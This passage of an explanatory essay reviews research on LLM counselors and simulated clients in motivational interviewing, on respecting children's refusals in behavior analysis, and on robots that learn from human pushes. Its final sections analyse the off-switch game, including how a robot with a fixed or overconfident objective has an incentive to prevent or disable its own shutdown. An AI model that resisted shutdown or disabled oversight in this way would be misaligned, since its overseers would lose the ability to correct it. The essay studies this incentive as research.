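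In another comparison, they trained a copy of Qwen3 only to imitate the good replies, without any replies to reject. Its persistence win rate fell to 35%, lower than after training against confrontation, and its attunement didn't improve. This complicates the explanation, because persistence can fall even when training doesn't punish confrontation. The good replies may have been gentler about the goal than Qwen3's usual replies.

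*AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that also improved a model's counseling by changing its instructions. A tailored prompt made GPT-4 reason through its reply before answering. It then gave inappropriate advice slightly less often and reflected more of what clients said, but human therapists remained slightly better overall.

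### Is less persistence worse counseling?

The three models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently. The results also depend on an automatic judge, which Chen and colleagues checked by asking three people with two years of counseling training to score 96 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.42 for attunement and only 0.13 for persistence. One of the three gave pushy replies high persistence scores, although the scoring is supposed to separate persistence from pushiness. When the coders compared pairs of replies instead, their majority agreed with the judge on persistence in 76% of the cases with a clear winner, which supports the direction of the result better than its size.

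Even if the drop is real, it may not be harmful. AnnoMI labels its sessions as good or bad examples of MI, so Chen and colleagues could compare the human therapists' scores in each group. Therapists averaged 1.56 for attunement in the good sessions and 0.49 in the bad ones, but they averaged only 1.66 for persistence in the good sessions, against 1.95 in the bad. A model that persists a little less may therefore be moving toward better counseling. Each score also covers a single reply, and a good counselor may drop a point in one reply to return to it later.

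Chen and colleagues limit their claims to MI, where persistence is legitimate "precisely because the client chose the goal". They don't assume the same scores make sense when a system imposes the goal, as an employer's exercise scheme might. Even in their own data, it is hard to verify that the client chose the goal. A language model read the first six turns of each session and summarized what the client had come to discuss, but people can discuss their drinking because someone sent them. If the student who thinks his drinking is normal never chose to cut down, then telling him "that's okay too" is the right response, and a fall in persistence is no loss. But with the man with the beers, the trained model endorsed a doubtful claim about alcohol, which would be a mistake whoever set the goal.

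### Simulated clients who hold out

Several other teams have tested whole counseling sessions by having a second language model play the client. Their first difficulty was that simulated clients are too easy to persuade.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, built 83 simulated smokers from conversations with real ones and used them to test three counselors, all running on GPT-5.2. One counselor was instructed to be persuasive and confrontational. When the simulated clients had only a smoker's profile and no further rules, this counselor got a commitment to a next step in 89% of sessions, compared with 94% for MIBot, a counselor designed to follow motivational interviewing. A developer who relied on this test could easily conclude that arguing works nearly as well as listening.

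The team then wrote stricter simulated clients. These reveal their reasons for quitting only when the counselor asks at the right stage, and they end the session if the counselor keeps pressing for a commitment too early. The confrontational counselor's success rate fell to 0%, and MIBot's fell to 23%. A third counselor reached 99%, but it received the simulator's signals about the client's state of mind, which no counselor has with a real person.

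The strict clients follow a rule that makes them refuse, or argue for smoking, whenever the counselor breaks MI's principles, so the 0% is built in and isn't evidence that confrontation fails with real smokers. The experiment does show that the easier test barely distinguished a bad counselor from a good one. The strict clients also aren't very lifelike, since they made up facts in about 47% of their turns, compared with 55% for the ordinary simulated clients and 7% for real smokers.

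In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated client on 1,849 counseling sessions, most of them rewritten to include resistance. Eight models counseled 100 of these clients and provoked resistance 38% to 52% of the time. Professional counselors rated how well each model handled resistance on a scale from 0 to 3. SoulChat2.0, a counseling model, scored highest at 2.14, just ahead of Psyche-R1, another counseling model, at 2.08 and the general-purpose GPT-5.1 at 2.04. MeChat, also built for counseling, scored lowest at 1.61, so specialized training evidently did not guarantee skill with resistant clients.

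Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, tested 19 counselor models on 30 simulated clients whose resistance depends on their beliefs about themselves. An automatic judge scored the general-purpose models highest. Clients cooperated with these models in more than 70% of turns, and when clients did resist, the models mostly explained psychology or asked for information. Qin and colleagues call this avoidance, and say the judge rewarded smooth conversation over real help.

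They may be right, but in MI, a counselor who provokes little resistance is doing part of the job well, as the reversal experiment with human therapists suggested. Distinguishing tact from avoidance requires checking whether the client's problem came up again. Qin and colleagues did ask four therapists to rate dialogues for staying on the main issue and making progress, and their own best system scored above 4 out of 5 on both. But the therapists rated only variants of that system and two other counseling models, not any of the general-purpose models accused of avoidance.

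The simulators also differ from one another. SoulChat2.0 met resistance in 39% of turns with Liu and colleagues' simulated clients and in 23% with Qin and colleagues'. Developers should be wary of any score from a single simulator.

### Grading replies to resistance

A scoring scale can also encourage the wrong behavior. One of the standard MI scales, reproduced in *MIThinker* (2026), rates how well a clinician "softens" sustain talk. The top score goes to a clinician who makes a marked and consistent effort to reduce the depth, strength or momentum of that talk. That makes sense for a skilled human who has already heard the client's arguments. A model trained to maximize the score could learn to steer clients away from their objections before the clients have explained them.

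*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of grades. Experienced counselors graded 3,836 replies that human counselors had written to resistant clients on Chinese online platforms. They marked four qualities in each reply as absent, weak or strong: respect for autonomy, alignment with the client's position, response to emotion, and a useful direction for the conversation.

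Only 15% of the human counselors' replies showed no respect for autonomy, but 41% gave the conversation no useful direction. Some of that 41% tried to change the client's mind by arguing, so the figure doesn't measure how often counselors gave in. Strong responses to emotion were rare, at 7%. Most counselors in this sample were neither harsh nor especially helpful, which is relevant when judging a chatbot against an ideal.

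Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model to assign the grades. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 77% to 81%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given no examples, scored between 42% and 59%. General-purpose models of that generation therefore judged replies to resistance poorly, although newer ones may do better.

The team then asked 43 novice counselors to answer ten resistant statements and revise their answers. The 22 who saw the model's grades and explanations improved more than the 21 who revised without them. However, the same model also graded the revisions, so the novices may have become better counselors, or they may have learned to write answers that the model grades highly. Independent human grading would show which happened.

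### Chatbots with real clients

*New Doc on the Block*, a review of AI systems that deliver motivational interviewing for health, found 15 studies, most of them pilots and early prototypes. Only three were randomized trials.

MIBot has counseled real people as well as simulated ones. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, had 106 smokers talk to it once. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. An automated check found that 98% of the chatbot's utterances followed motivational interviewing standards, a higher share than for human counselors, but the smokers rated its empathy lower than human counselors' is typically rated. The study had no comparison group, so the rise could have come from spending time thinking about quitting, and greater confidence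 doesn't mean the smokers went on to quit.

The profiles for the simulated clients came from these same smokers' conversations. The same chatbot can score very well on adherence to MI, show promising effects on real smokers' confidence, and do poorly at getting commitments from strict simulated clients. The three measures capture different things, and none shows whether anyone smoked less.

A larger trial did measure behavior. *Motivational interviewing chatbot improves lifestyle in primary healthcare settings* (2026) reports on 627 adults in Hong Kong, aged 45 to 75, who had or were at risk of high blood pressure or diabetes. Half were randomly assigned to use an automated MI chatbot for twelve weeks on top of their usual care, and the rest had usual care alone. At the end, the chatbot group did 576 more MET-minutes of physical activity a week than the other group. MET-minutes combine time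 with intensity, and this difference is equivalent to roughly two and a half hours of brisk walking. The chatbot group also ate about a quarter of a portion more fruit and vegetables a day, and the effects lasted to the nine-month follow-up.

These gains are useful, but there are reasons for caution. The main analysis included only 460 of the 627 participants, and people knew whether they had the chatbot. Those who used it as intended benefited more, but people who stick with a program are often more motivated from the start. The trial also doesn't show whether avoiding arguments helped, because the comparison group had no chatbot. Reminders and regular attention might explain much of the benefit. To find out, researchers would have to give another group a chatbot with the same advice and schedule but a more directive style.

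## Children who may leave a behavioral treatment session

Most people who see a counselor about their drinking can argue or stop coming, but a four-year-old in treatment for hitting people can do much less. Her parents agreed to the treatment, other adults chose its goals, and one of them may be blocking the door. For decades, therapists have often tried to make sure that such children's protests changed nothing, though some now let the child leave the session.

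These therapists practice applied behavior analysis (ABA), which tries to change behavior by changing what happens before and after it. Most of them work with autistic people. ABA's central idea is that behavior has a function, meaning a result that keeps it going. Suppose a girl hits her teacher when he puts a worksheet in front of her, and he takes the worksheet away. Hitting got rid of the worksheet, so she will probably do it again.

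The teacher may be wrong about why she hits, so an analyst can test the explanation with a functional analysis. The analyst runs several short sessions and varies what happens when she hits. In one, the analyst gives her worksheets and removes them for half a minute whenever she hits. In another, the analyst ignores her until she hits and then pays attention to her. In a third, she can play, has company and doesn't have to do anything. If she hits often in the worksheet sessions and rarely in the others, the function of her hitting is escape.

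*Chaining Differential Reinforcement of Compliance and Functional Communication Training* (2025) reports that about 26% of published cases are maintained by escape. The test matters because similar behavior can have different functions. MacNaul, Cividini-Motta and Randall (2024) assessed four autistic children in *Differential Reinforcement without Extinction*. Three were misbehaving to get toys or other things back, and only Leo, who was ten, was trying to get out of reading.

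A functional analysis can show that the girl wants the worksheet gone, but not why. She may find it too hard or dull, or she may have slept badly or have a toothache.

### Outlasting the child, or teaching her to ask

One response to the finding is escape extinction, in which refusing or protesting no longer gets the child out of the task. The teacher leaves the worksheet on the table and repeats the instruction. In a common version, he tells the girl what to do, then shows her, and finally takes her hand and moves it through the task.

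Slocum and Vollmer (2015) note that treatments for escape behavior sometimes need extinction to be fully effective. They add that physical guidance may be undesirable, and can be dangerous or impossible when the client is bigger than the staff. A child may hit harder at first, or start doing something else dangerous. Staff who can't follow the procedure consistently can make the problem worse.

Functional communication training starts from the same finding but gives the girl a better way to get what she wants. The teacher shows her how to say "break, please" or hand over a card, and when she does, he lets her stop.

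*Reducing behavior problems through functional communication training* (Carr and Durand, 1985) tested this approach with four children with developmental disabilities, and problem behavior fell in all four. Carr and Durand proposed that a tantrum and a sentence can serve the same purpose for a child, so a child who learns to use the sentence should have fewer tantrums. In a later study, *Functional communication training to reduce challenging behavior*, Durand and Carr taught three students who were escaping schoolwork to ask for help. A student who asks for help, unlike one who asks for a break, keeps the task and changes only how they do it.

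Analysts usually combine communication training with extinction, so that asking starts to work and hitting stops working. Extinction alone also reduces hitting by making it useless, but it doesn't give the child another way to refuse.

That other way also has to keep working, because a child who learns that polite requests no longer work has a reason to go back to hitting. No school can grant a break every time a child asks, so analysts gradually reward fewer requests. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* reports that destructive behavior rose again in 19 of 25 treatments when analysts did this. The researchers counted any rise above the previous stage of treatment, however small, but on many occasions the behavior reached clinically unacceptable levels.

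### What autistic people object to

Many autistic people who have been through ABA object to its emphasis on compliance. *Bringing Assent into Behavior Analysis* summarizes their complaints as traumatic experiences, lost autonomy and lasting difficulty speaking up for themselves. If adults always outlast the refusals of the girl with the worksheet, she may learn that saying no has no effect, and later find it hard to refuse other people.

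Analysts may not recognize a refusal even when a client says it aloud. Allen, Mellon and colleagues (2024), in *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, give the example of classifying "no" as noncompliance when an autistic client says it and as self-advocacy when someone else does. McComas, Wilczynski and colleagues (2025), in *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis*, see a similar double standard in teaching autistic people to tolerate unpleasant situations when other adults leave a party they aren't enjoying.

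Extinction can also hide the cause of the resistance. If the girl has a toothache and the teacher outlasts her, the hitting may stop while the tooth still hurts. *Affirming Neurodiversity within Applied Behavior Analysis* (Mathur, Renz and Tarbox, 2024) lists excessive escape extinction and forced tolerance of sensory discomfort among the practices critics associate with worse mental health. It recommends asking clients why they behave as they do and recording their emotions as well as their behavior.

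*Cortical Vision Impairment (CVI)-informed assessment and treatment of challenging behavior* shows why cooperation needs to be measured as well as outbursts. Adam, a boy whose brain had trouble processing what he saw, had 3.28 outbursts a minute when adults gave him tasks. Extinction combined with rewards for better behavior cut this roughly in half. When his therapists added strategies adapted to his vision and made his breaks more enjoyable, the rate fell to 0.62, and he cooperated fully in the last three sessions. When they removed the vision strategies, outbursts stayed low, at 0.33 a minute, but he cooperated only 24% of the time. His cooperation rose to 77% when they restored the strategies.

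Someone who counted only outbursts would have concluded that Adam no longer needed the vision strategies. His case shows that a person can stop protesting while the original problem is still there. It doesn't show that extinction was unnecessary, because he is one boy and extinction remained part of every treatment he had.

Critics also object to some of the treatment's goals, and gentler teaching wouldn't resolve that objection. According to Suckle (2025), much mainstream ABA tries to make autistic people appear non-autistic. Analysts have long tried to stop children from flapping their hands or rocking, often hoping to help them fit in. McComas and colleagues point to research suggesting that these movements help people regulate themselves and communicate. So a child who resists a lesson in keeping her hands still may have better reasons than the adults who planned it.

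Children with little speech are especially vulnerable to goals like these because other people usually speak for them. When choosing goals, analysts often interview parents and other caregivers, but less often find out what the client wants. McComas and colleagues don't expect every client to explain their views in words. An analyst can offer a choice of activities, let the client try two ways of teaching and see which one they choose again, or watch for enthusiasm, distress and refusal. These methods are better for learning which activity a client prefers than whether they want a skill they have never had.

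Researchers disagree about how often ABA causes lasting harm. Allen and colleagues cite interviews in which autistic adults credited ABA with some benefits, including what one called the "gift of speech", but also described long-term harm to their mental health and bodily autonomy. Other researchers have linked ABA to post-traumatic stress, though some behavior analysts reject those researchers' methods. One reply in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* to the charge that extinction causes trauma is that extinction only means withholding a reward that used to follow a behavior. The definition is accurate, but it doesn't settle what a child feels when she is trying to escape a page and an adult moves her hand across it.

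### When a child withdraws assent

Reform-minded analysts have borrowed the idea of assent from medicine and research ethics. A child can't legally consent to treatment, but she can assent by showing that she is willing to take part. Breaux and Smith (2023), in *Assent in applied behaviour analysis and positive behaviour support*, argue that analysts should also honor assent withdrawal, which a child might show by saying no or pushing the materials away.

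Analysts need a way to recognize assent in a child who doesn't speak. *Before the Potty Party* suggests several for toilet training. The child might walk into the bathroom willingly, put a happy or sad face on a picture of it, or try part of the procedure first. Silence is a poor substitute for these responses, and *Children and bioethics* notes that in research, a "mere failure to object" doesn't count as assent.

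According to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, the American ethics code for behavior analysts tells them to obtain assent "when relevant", which leaves much to the analyst's judgment. Researchers have also said little about how they obtain assent. Allen and colleagues report that only 28 of 187 studies described it in detail.

### Five children who could leave

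Rajaraman and colleagues built a treatment, the enhanced choice model, around the child's freedom to leave. They developed it after assessing Jeffrey, a nine-year-old with anxiety and attention problems who hit people and sometimes ran off to dangerous places. His behavior became unsafe when analysts used escape extinction with physical guidance during the assessment, so the team wanted a way to treat him without touching him.

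They tried the model with Jeffrey and two four-year-olds, Allie and Jackson, at a clinic, and then with Peter, eight, and Hank, nine, at a special school. All five had a history of dangerous behavior that got worse when adults tried to restrain or move them. All five could speak, and two were autistic.

At each visit, a child could choose to practice, hang out or leave. In practice sessions, the analyst first let the child play, gave them attention and did what they asked. The analyst then interrupted this, and the child learned to ask for it back, then to accept a "no" calmly, and finally to do longer and harder tasks. By the last stage, the child got it back right after asking in 20% of trials. In another 20%, they had to accept a "no" first, and in the remaining 60% they also had to do at least one task. The child couldn't predict which would happen.

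A child who chose to hang out got toys and adult company without any tasks, in another room at the clinic or in a marked corner at school. Children didn't have to behave well to go there, and could ask or just walk over, even during an outburst. The adults had agreed not to bargain with children who asked to leave altogether. Those children went home with a parent from the clinic, or back to class at school.

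The analysts still used some extinction. When a child misbehaved during practice, they withheld toys and attention and repeated the instruction with words and gestures every five to ten seconds. But they never physically guided the child through the task, and the child could always walk away. They also explained beforehand what the hardest part would be, and sometimes let the child choose what to work on, where, or how.

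| Child | Time spent practicing | Times they chose to hang out | Visits they ended early | Dangerous acts during treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | 88% | 1 (3 minutes) | 4 | 0 |
| Allie | 99% | 3 (8 minutes) | Not offered | 0 |
| Jackson | 92% | 10 (115 minutes) | 1 | 3 |
| Peter | 99% | 9 (4 minutes) | 5 | 3 |
| Hank | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Allie couldn't leave early because her mother drove a long way to the clinic and asked the team to drop that option. Peter's 99% covers only time within sessions, so it leaves out the time he missed by going back to class.

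The children practiced 96% of the time on average, although they could have had toys and company without practicing. By the end, all problem behavior had stopped, even though the children spent between a third and half of each session without those rewards. Peter's and Hank's teachers then ran the treatment in their classrooms, where the boys could still hang out but couldn't leave, and it kept working. Both teachers were very satisfied, but they weren't sure they could fit the treatment into ordinary lessons, given the staff and space it needed.

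The results are encouraging, but they don't show that the freedom to leave was responsible for them. Rajaraman and colleagues changed several things at once and had no comparison group receiving the usual treatment. Dangerous behavior was also rare in most of the children's assessments, where the analysts rewarded milder behavior such as whining before it could escalate. Other studies suggest that mild and dangerous behavior usually have the same function, so treating one probably treats the other. Still, the study can't show that this treatment was safer than the usual one.

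It's also unclear why the children stayed. Rajaraman and colleagues think the children may have preferred earning rewards to getting them free, as children and animals have done in other experiments. But Peter may have stayed because he could play tag during practice in the empty library, while the corner where he hung out had no room for it. The team didn't formally ask the children what they thought.

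The children could leave a session, but the final goal was still for them to cooperate with tasks that adults chose. The analysts considered treatment complete only after two visits in which the child never hung out or left. When a child left, they took it as a sign that the child wasn't ready, and they had no plan for treating it as evidence that the goal was wrong.

### Children who mostly stay away

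Wooden's *Effectiveness of an Enhanced Choice Model (ECM)* reports that later studies have repeated the success, but Wooden's own study did not. That study combined the freedom to leave with a simpler treatment for one child who had very little speech. Problem behavior fell, but the child didn't complete more tasks and spent most of the time outside treatment.

This may be the most useful result for judging the model, because the original five children provided little evidence of what happens when a child keeps leaving. The child was calmer but learned little of what the adults wanted to teach. The tasks or rewards may have been wrong for this child, or a treatment that relies heavily on explanation and discussion may suit children who talk. It is impossible to tell which from one child and a different treatment.

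McComas and colleagues accept that lost teaching time is a valid concern. They suggest looking for what would make the child willing to take part, such as different materials, a different order of tasks or a better time of day. They also argue that a distressed child learns little, so keeping her in the room may not gain much teaching time. This argument is plausible, but they acknowledge that researchers haven't yet tested most of their recommendations.

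Another team conceded more. In *The Performance-based IISCA Can Inform Effective and Socially Meaningful Skill-based Treatment* (2025), analysts responded to any dangerous behavior by immediately giving the person the break, toys and attention they wanted. The team saw little or no challenging behavior during treatment, even though this response should in theory have taught people to use dangerous behavior to get what they wanted. The analysts were also teaching other ways to get the same things, so people seldom needed to do anything dangerous.

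### When giving way made things worse

Giving way has gone badly in other cases. MacNaul and colleagues describe a series of 21 hospital inpatients treated by Hagopian's team. Eleven received communication training without extinction, so misbehaving brought them the same result as asking. None of the 11 reached the goal of a 90% reduction in problem behavior, which instead rose by an average of 17.4%. The team then used extinction, punishment or both to bring it down.

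This is serious evidence against simply adding a polite way to refuse. If hitting gets the girl a break as quickly as asking, she has little reason to ask, especially if she has been hitting for years and has only just learned the phrase. Anyone who proposes honoring every protest has to explain why the same thing wouldn't happen again.

MacNaul and colleagues tested a treatment in which problem behavior still got children what they wanted, but asking got it sooner or for longer. Dominick, a two-year-old, got a favorite item at once if he asked for it, but waited 40 seconds if he misbehaved. In another version, he had to wait either way, but asking got him the item for 35 seconds and misbehaving for only 10. Both versions reduced problem behavior in all four children and increased their requests.

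The two sets of results are compatible, because Hagopian's patients got nothing extra for asking. But MacNaul and colleagues recruited participants through flyers, and the children's behavior was probably less severe than that of hospital inpatients. Before treatment, the researchers had also given better rewards for misbehavior than for asking, which would have made the later improvement look larger. MacNaul's study suggests that extinction isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show how to treat someone who is seriously injuring themselves.

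Under the enhanced choice model, hitting didn't get the children their toys back during practice, but they could stop practicing without hitting anyone. Teachers who want to honor refusals could do the same for the girl with the worksheet by making it easier for her to leave the table by walking away than by fighting.

### How much a child's "no" can tell an adult

Some behavior analysts think the reformers put too much weight on assent. *Assent in Applied Behavior Analysis* argues that saying yes or no is itself behavior, and depends on what the person has gotten by saying it before and on their ability to judge a treatment's risks and benefits. If saying no always gets the girl a tablet computer, she may say no to lessons she would otherwise enjoy. Her refusals would then be better evidence that she wants the tablet than that she dislikes the lessons. The paper warns that honoring every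 refusal could deprive children of opportunities to learn.

An adult who distrusts a child's "no" because it is rewarded should be just as wary of a rewarded "yes". Children may agree to a session because it has the best toys, as Peter may have done, or because refusing has never worked. The adult should vary the rewards and see whether the child's choice changes. If the girl refuses worksheets whatever she gets for refusing, the worksheets are probably the problem.

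Capacity is harder to deal with, because changing the rewards won't help a four-year-old understand an infection. McComas and colleagues want analysts to honor refusals wherever possible, but they make exceptions for safety and for long-term quality of life. They also say that no school can let a child hurt others. The safety exception is easier to apply, because a teacher can usually see when a child is about to run into traffic. "Long-term quality of life" could justify almost any lesson, including the ones that autistic adults now say harmed them.

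Research ethics gives more weight to a child's objection than medical ethics does. A study may do little for the child who takes part, so she can usually leave without losing much, but she can lose more by stopping medical care. *A Tale of Two Capacities* says that researchers should respect dissent, which may take the form of physical signs of distress. *Children and bioethics* says that assent shows respect for the child as a person, since her parents' permission already protects her. *Developing a new justification for assent* adds that including children in decisions about research teaches them to make decisions, even when adults keep the final say.

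Suppose the girl with the worksheet also has diabetes and screams when her father brings out the insulin. He can't let her refuse it, because she could die without it. But he may still learn from her screaming that the needle hurts, that she is frightened, or that nobody warned her it was coming. He can let her choose which leg to use and whether to count to three, and he can ask her doctor about a less painful needle. He shouldn't ask her whether she wants the injection, because he would have to overrule her if she said no.

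## A person pushing a robot arm off its path

The father with the insulin has to judge how much his daughter's screams should change what he does. Robotics researchers have tried to write a similar judgment as an equation. Their usual example is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table while someone sits nearby. The arm holds the cup too high, and the person pushes the arm down.

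The standard way to handle a push is impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when the person pushes, which keeps them safe, and returns to the path when they let go. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, just as it would a bump from a passing cart. If the person wants the arm to carry a cup lower, they have to keep pushing all the way to the table.

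*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) argues that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong. On this view, a push gives the robot information about what its objective should be, and the robot should use it to change how it does the rest of the task.

### From a push to a new objective

The robot describes each path by a few features, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Every feature has a weight that sets how much it matters. The score of a path $\xi$ is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights:

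$$R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\Phi(\xi)$ is the list of feature totals along the path and $\theta$ is the list of weights. Only the person knows the right weights. The robot has an estimate, $\hat\theta$, and follows the path $\xi_r$ that scores highest under that estimate.

When the person pushes, the robot first works out what path they might have wanted. The push happens at one moment, so the algorithm spreads its effect along the path:

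$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

$U_h$ contains the push at the moment it happened and zeros at all other times. The matrix $A^{-1}$ moves the neighboring points along with the pushed one while keeping the start and end fixed, and $\mu$ sets how far the path bends. The result, $\xi_h$, is a smooth path that passes lower over the table.

The next step is a likelihood, meaning how probable the person's path would be if a given set of weights were right. Its logarithm is roughly

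$$\log P \approx \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \lambda\,\|\xi_h-\xi_r\|^2$$

The push is more probable under weights that give the person's path a much higher score than the robot's. The last term makes large changes less probable, because pushing takes effort. The formula assumes that people are roughly rational, meaning they tend to improve the path by their own standards but sometimes make mistakes.

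Finally, the robot looks for weights that explain the push without straying far from its current estimate. The effort term doesn't depend on the weights and drops out, so for a single push the robot maximizes

$$\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

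If the person's path has more of a feature than the robot's path, the weight of that feature goes up. The number $\alpha$ sets how much one push can change the weights. If $\alpha$ is zero, the weights never change and the arm goes back to behaving like a spring.

The robot then replans its path with the new weights. Because it learned a weight and not just a new path, it will also carry the cup low over a second table that nobody has pushed it toward.

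### One push in numbers

Suppose the robot can measure how close the cup is to the table but gives this no weight, and gives uprightness a weight of 0.5. Both features run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the cup a little.

| | Closeness to the table | Uprightness of the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's path | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Path the push implies | 0.7 | 0.8 |
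| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Old weight | 0 | 0.5 |
| New weight | 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |

Under the old weights, the robot's high path scored 0.45 and the person's lower path scored 0.40, so the robot chose the high path. Under the new weights, the high path scores about 0.47 and the lower path about 0.50, so the robot now chooses the lower path.

But the robot has also slightly lowered the weight on keeping the cup upright, which the person never intended. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which updates only the feature that changed most. This still raises the weight on the table feature to 0.2 but leaves the weight on uprightness at 0.5. The rule will update the wrong feature if the person accidentally changes it more than the one they meant to change.

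### Trials with people

Losey and colleagues first compared the learning controller with an ordinary impedance controller. Ten people from the Berkeley campus worked with a seven-jointed arm that began each task with a wrong objective. It tilted the cup, carried it too high, or carried it over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with each controller.

People pushed the learning arm with less force and for less time, and it came closer to the path they were supposed to teach it. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the impedance controller. They didn't find it more predictable, though. One participant said that after a hard push "it would seem to fall into another mode".

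An impedance controller doesn't store anything from a push, so it was bound to need more pushes than a robot that learns. A simulation compared the learning robot with a stronger alternative, which kept the path as the push had changed it but learned no weights. The learning robot still needed fewer corrections, because it could replan the whole path around the laptop.

The second trial, with twelve people, compared the two update rules. When the cup's height and angle were both wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the robot closer to the right weights. When only the height was wrong, that rule protected the angle but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks, updating one feature at a time led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people said they had less to undo. Their total effort was about the same under both rules.

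In both trials, the researchers chose the correct objective and showed it to the participants beforehand, so everyone was trying to teach the same thing. The robot also already had a feature for that objective. The results show that a robot can recover a known objective from somewhat clumsy pushes. At home, though, people may disagree about how to carry a cup, or may not know what they want until they see it done.

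### Letting a person press the off switch

A person may also want a robot to stop altogether. A robot that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would do better by leaving its off switch enabled.

In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it is about to clear a pile of papers off a desk. There is a 0.6 probability that the papers are trash, in which case clearing them is worth +10 to the person, and a 0.4 probability that the person needs them, in which case clearing them is worth −20. The person knows which is true.

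| The robot's choice | Papers are trash (0.6) | Person needs the papers (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the desk at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let a faultless person decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will stop it only when stopping is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the robot's incentive to wait as

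$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

$U$ is the value of the action, $E$ is the average over the robot's uncertainty, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. In the example, the incentive is 6 − 0 = 6. With a faultless person, the incentive is provably never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

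The proof requires the person's choice to depend on the value of the action. If the robot treats the switch as going off at random, waiting gives it no information. Waiting would then average −1 if the robot had a 50% chance of being stopped, which is worse than switching off. An impedance controller also treats pushes as random.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person errs with probability $e$, whichever answer is right. They let the robot clear away trash with probability $1-e$ and let it clear away papers they need with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

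$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 20 \times e = 6 - 14e$$

Waiting beats switching off as long as $e$ is below 6/14, or about 0.43, so the person can be wrong quite often and still be worth consulting. If they err one time in ten, waiting is worth 4.6. If that person stops the robot, the probability that they need the papers rises from 40% to about 86%.

That threshold depends on the numbers and on the kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, someone might fairly often stop the robot from throwing out trash but would seldom let it throw out a passport.

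The result depends heavily on the robot's confidence. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the papers are trash. Clearing them at once averages 9.7, while waiting averages $9.9 - 10.1e$, where $e$ is the person's error rate. Waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time. If a person who errs one time in ten stops this robot, it will still be about 92% sure that the papers are trash.

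If the robot is 100% certain, being stopped can't change its estimate, and any chance of human error makes waiting the worse choice. The same is true of the robot arm if its weights are fixed. Addiction counselors who took every denial as a symptom had put themselves in a similar position.

Sometimes a robot should be confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it well. But a robot that is too uncertain can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and this problem gets worse as the number of possible actions grows. A designer should therefore make the robot as uncertain as the evidence warrants, which is difficult because a robot with a badly wrong objective may also be wrong about how certain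 to be.

The game covers only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the papers another way, it might gain by disabling the switch, reading them and then deciding for itself. The game also assumes that the person knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) treats this as a major limitation, because a powerful AI may have information that people lack. It extends the game to cases where each side knows something the other doesn't. If the robot has read the papers and the person has only glanced at the pile, a stop is weaker evidence that the papers matter.

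### A push that no known feature explains

Even a robot that is unsure of its weights can misread a push. Suppose someone pushes the arm away because they don't want coffee on their shirt, and the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to lower the cup. The robot can update only the weights it has, so it learns to carry the cup closer to the table.

Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, point out that the usual methods estimate which of the robot's hypotheses is right but assume that one of them is. They propose checking how efficiently the person pushed. Someone who wants the cup lower will push roughly straight down. If a person pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops slightly, they probably wanted something else or bumped the arm by accident, since they could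 have lowered the cup with far less effort.

The robot compares the actual push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

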